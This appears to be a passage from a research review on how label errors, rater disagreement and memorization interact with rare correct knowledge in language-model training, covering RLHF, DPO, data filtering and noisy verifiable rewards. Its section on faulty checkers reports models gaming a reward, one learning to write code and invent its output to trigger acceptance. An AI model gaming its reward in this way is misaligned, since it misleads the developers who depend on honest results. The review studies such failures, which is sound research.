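Both tests use errors that have something in common. When a wrong label is isolated on a singleton, there may be no shared effect for the method to remove, because finding one mislabelled colugo tells us little about a mislabelled beetle. Like the curvature edit, dampening could harm rare correct knowledge. Goel and colleagues did not test rare correct facts, and they leave the problem of correct examples flagged by mistake to future work.

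### Confining memorization to removable parts

Another approach is to control during training where a model stores memorized material. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried this for language models in *Memorization Sinks*. All text shares some neurons, while each training sequence also has an identifier that switches on its own set of extra neurons whenever the sequence is repeated. Training on other text keeps overwriting details of that sequence in the shared neurons but interferes much less with its extra neurons, so the memorized details tend to accumulate there. In models with over a billion parameters, they showed that switching off the extra neurons after training reduces recitation while preserving general language ability.

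The method was designed for text repeated many times, and the experiments measured recitation and general language performance, not the recall of rare correct facts. The identifier distinguishes one sequence from another but doesn't indicate whether a sequence is true. Switching off all the extra neurons would remove a rare fact stored there along with a false one. Switching off only the neurons for known errors would be more selective, but someone would have to find the errors first.

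A new question about an obscure author doesn't include the identifier of the document that mentioned the author, so it won't switch on that document's neurons. A fact stored only in those neurons would be protected from interference but unavailable when someone needed it. To be useful, the fact must also be stored in the shared neurons, where false facts could be stored too. Researchers could test this directly by training such a model on rare facts, some true and some false, and asking about them in new words before and after switching off the extra neurons.

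## What follows for models trained on human feedback?

Developers also train language models on human judgments of the models' own outputs. Each label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater preferred. Feldman's argument should apply to these labels when some kinds of question are rare and the right choice on one kind reveals little about the right choice on another. This is an inference from classification theory, and only parts of it have been tested on models trained this way.

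### How comparisons train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a reward model, which gives every response a score $r$. The usual model of a rater's choice is

$$\Pr[A\text{ preferred to }B]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training the reward model raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the comparisons to make chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less so.

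*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyzes the effect of a comparison that appears only once. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. By the formula, the rater picks the better response in that single comparison with probability 0.73. Whichever response the rater picks, widening the score gap in its favor always fits the choice better, so full training pushes the gap towards infinity. In the 27% of cases where the rater picks the third response, it gets the highest score, and a language model trained only to maximize the score will produce it every time.

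A classifier that memorizes a mislabeled singleton makes a mistake only when that kind of example comes up again. Reinforcement learning favors responses that the reward model scores highly, so it can turn a rare scoring error into a common output. Feldman's theorem doesn't cover this change of distribution. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage, and so does training the reward model for a single pass over the data, as is common.

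Zhu and colleagues propose moving the labels towards the model's own predictions after each pass. In their simple setting, the method learns from pairs that raters have compared often enough and ignores the rest. This avoids the runaway score, but the comparison it ignores is correct 73% of the time.

### A correct judgment that looks like an error

A user who takes lithium asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One response is fluent and reassuring, and says ordinary doses are fine. The other is clumsier but warns that ibuprofen can raise blood lithium to toxic levels. Four of five raters choose the fluent response. The fifth, a pharmacist, rejects it because it lacks the warning.

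If all five raters were equally reliable and made independent errors on 10% of comparisons, a four-to-one split would favour the majority by 729 to 1. A filter built on that assumption would treat the pharmacist's choice as an error. Suppose instead that lay raters choose the fluent response 90% of the time when it is sound and 70% of the time when it has a fault like this one, and that the pharmacist is right 95% of the time. If a fault was as likely as not before the vote, the odds are about 7 to 1 that the pharmacist is right. The four lay votes are weak evidence because they would probably have been the same in either case. The confidence margin of the pharmacist's label therefore depends on who cast each vote, which a simple majority count does not record.

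Experts and lay raters disagree in real preference data. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studies MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one settles splits within a pair. These figures can't show which side was right. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons, so one expert's vote isn't a reliable standard.

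Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why raters disagreed in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers checked by hand, errors in a response contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, because some raters missed the errors or minded them less. If the samples are representative, cases like the pharmacist's could therefore make up at most about 5 or 6% of all comparisons in either dataset.

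Most of the other disagreements came from taste or unclear prompts. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of them. Feldman's model doesn't cover these cases, because it gives each kind of example a single true label, and someone who prefers short answers hasn't made a mistake.

Some dataset makers filter by agreement anyway. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a dataset whose makers removed 15% of samples because raters reached no consensus. In its 2022 work on RLHF, by contrast, Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out.

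Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed comparisons as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual vote. A reward model that predicted a range of scores was better at identifying disputed comparisons, with an AUC 0.16 higher. Such a model could help a developer decide which comparisons to send to a specialist, but it doesn't show whether the minority is right.

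### One rater's slip

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often raters slip. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If each person had a stable preference and slipped independently each time, a slip rate of 20% would produce this figure, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. The real rate is probably lower, because consistency was poor mainly where the first preference had been slight, and some of those people may not have had a firm preference.

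Suppose a rater who makes mistakes 20% of the time judges the dataset's only comparison about lithium. A mistake would act like a wrong label on a singleton. By the break-even rule, the reward model should still fit the label unless the other comparisons predict the right choice more than 80% of the time. But fitting the label helps less than in a ten-class problem, because a random guess between two options is already right half the time.

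A second judgment would reveal many careless mistakes, but on this question it would help only if the second rater knew about lithium. Even three judgments can be hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may reflect a real disagreement or one rater misreading the post.

Independent errors tend to cancel out in an average over many raters, but not all inconsistency is random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent raters in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

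### A bias that raters share

If most lay raters prefer fluent medical answers to accurate ones, the same mistake recurs across thousands of comparisons. The reward model can learn it as a general pattern, and each comparison has a memorization score near zero, like the 400 bats marked "bird". Differential privacy, curvature editing and second-split forgetting all act on labels that the rest of the data does not support, so we should expect them to leave a shared bias in place. None of the studies described here tested this on a reward model.

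There is good evidence that raters share such biases. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer.

A shared bias also makes the pharmacist's judgment look more suspicious, because that judgment becomes an exception to a well-supported rule, like the cow on sand. Using a language model as judge instead of the majority may not help, because all three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

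The clearest controlled comparison of isolated and repeated errors comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person checks the answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, even at rates of 50%. When the checker instead accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

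The words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but it learned to include "python" by writing code and inventing the output. Training made the rewarded behaviour more common, so total collapse was possible even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the damage depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. By analogy, a bias towards fluent answers should do more harm than the same number of scattered errors, because a language model can produce fluent text whenever it is rewarded for doing so. The analogy is reasonable but still needs testing with human raters. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that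 trained a model included Qwen models.

### Filtering out difficult comparisons

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, proposed removing the comparisons that a model finds hardest. They measured difficulty in three steps:

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to calculate the loss on the half it did not train on.
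3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each comparison.

For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\hat\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\hat\pi$ is the model trained on the other half, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is high when the other comparisons have taught the model to favour the rejected response. Like other measures based on held-out predictions, it should therefore rank both wrong labels and rare correct ones among the hardest.

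Training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses with GPT-4-Turbo's on 805 prompts. Larger models could use more of the difficult data. On a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

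To test whether wrong labels were responsible, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The result makes it unlikely that most of these labels were wrong, but a harmful minority still could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would correct those and spoil the other 70%, leaving more errors than before. Reversing only the labels that disagreed with a separate reward model raised Mistral's win rate slightly, to 13.1%, though the reward model may share the raters' biases.

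Their examples show the mixture of wrong labels and rare cases that long-tail theory predicts. They judged two of the three hardest comparisons to be mislabelled. The comparisons sampled near the point where performance began to fall were labelled correctly but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

AlpacaEval 2 probably would not reveal a loss of rare skills. Suppose filtering destroyed a model's ability to answer the kinds of question that make up 2% of the prompts, or about 16 of the 805. If its win rate on those had been 12.5%, the overall rate would fall by only 0.25 points, which a 16-point gain would hide. Jha found the same insensitivity in rankings of six models, which did not change when expert labels replaced crowd labels.

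A separate test of school mathematics did show a loss. Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half of the data. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the removal of difficult examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored lower with filtering than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Mathematics is a common skill with a standard test, but nobody would notice a similar loss of rarer knowledge, such as drug interactions, without testing for it.

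Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite filter. They rank comparisons by the bracketed difference in the formula above, multiplied by $\beta$, and keep the hardest 10%, which have the lowest values. Training on this subset matched or beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their tests. An important difference is that they score comparisons with a model that has already had preference training, instead of one trained on half of the same data.

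Both groups used UltraFeedback, so the choice of dataset alone doesn't explain their conflicting results. Qi and colleagues classify UltraFeedback as synthetic, so results on it are indirect evidence about human raters. Neither result justifies a general rule about difficult comparisons.

### Reasoning models trained on wrong answers

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with reference answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program rewards those that match the reference. A wrong reference can mislead the model only if some attempt matches it. A preference label lacks this safeguard, because both responses already exist and a wrong label always rewards the worse one.

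Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested both kinds of wrong reference answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 800 mathematics problems after replacing between 10% and 90% of the reference answers with wrong ones. "Inactive" errors were strings the model was unlikely to produce, and "active" errors were wrong answers from its own attempts.

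They also tried correcting the references during training. After a few passes, their method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and was also the most common over earlier passes. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model averaged 24.8.

| Wrong references | Inactive errors | Inactive, with correction | Active errors | Active, with correction |
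|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The correction works because what the model learns from correctly labelled problems carries over to mislabelled ones. Early in training, its accuracy rose about equally on both groups, and in the run with 50% active errors, more than 90% of the answers that the method selected were right. Choosing low-loss problems, a common method in image classification, scored only 18.1 with 50% active errors, compared with 34.8 for choosing at random. Yang and colleagues explain that a low loss here often means that all the attempts were right or all were wrong, so the model can learn little more from the problem.

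They set aside problems whose correct answer the model cannot yet produce, which is where rare knowledge would matter most. Suppose a correct reference depends on an unusual fact, and the model's attempts increasingly agree on a plausible wrong answer. That answer meets both conditions, so the method would overwrite the correct reference, with the model's own attempts in the same role as the four lay raters.

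Average scores can hide such losses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models trained on their own majority answers. Across the three, the models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how real human errors affect training. They checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. They also found that 16.4% of the answers in a mathematics dataset meant to contain only wrong answers were correct, which had made earlier models look more tolerant of errors than they were. Algorithms designed to tolerate or correct noisy rewards helped little on the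 cleaned set of wrong answers. Some of these algorithms assume independent errors, whereas real mistakes depend on the question.

### Which conclusions rest on tests?

| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| One wrong comparison can dominate what a model learns to produce | Proved for a simple model without a neural network |
| Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones | Tested with automatic checkers |
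| Filtering difficult comparisons can remove a skill | Observed in mathematics, with synthetic preferences and a possible formatting effect |
| Fitting rare comparisons improves answers to similar rare questions | Inferred from classification theory |
| Agreement filters cost a model specialist knowledge | Inferred from the theory and from measured disagreement between raters |
| Suppressing memorization leaves shared biases in place | Inferred from the definition of the memorization score |

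*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) makes the related argument that rare kinds of preference give a reward model too little training signal and leave it overconfident, but this too is a conceptual proposal. A direct test would start with comparisons that specialists have checked, each the only one of its kind in the dataset. Researchers could train one model with all of these comparisons, a second without them, and a third on the data that passes an agreement filter. Specialists would then judge the three models' answers to new questions of the same kinds.
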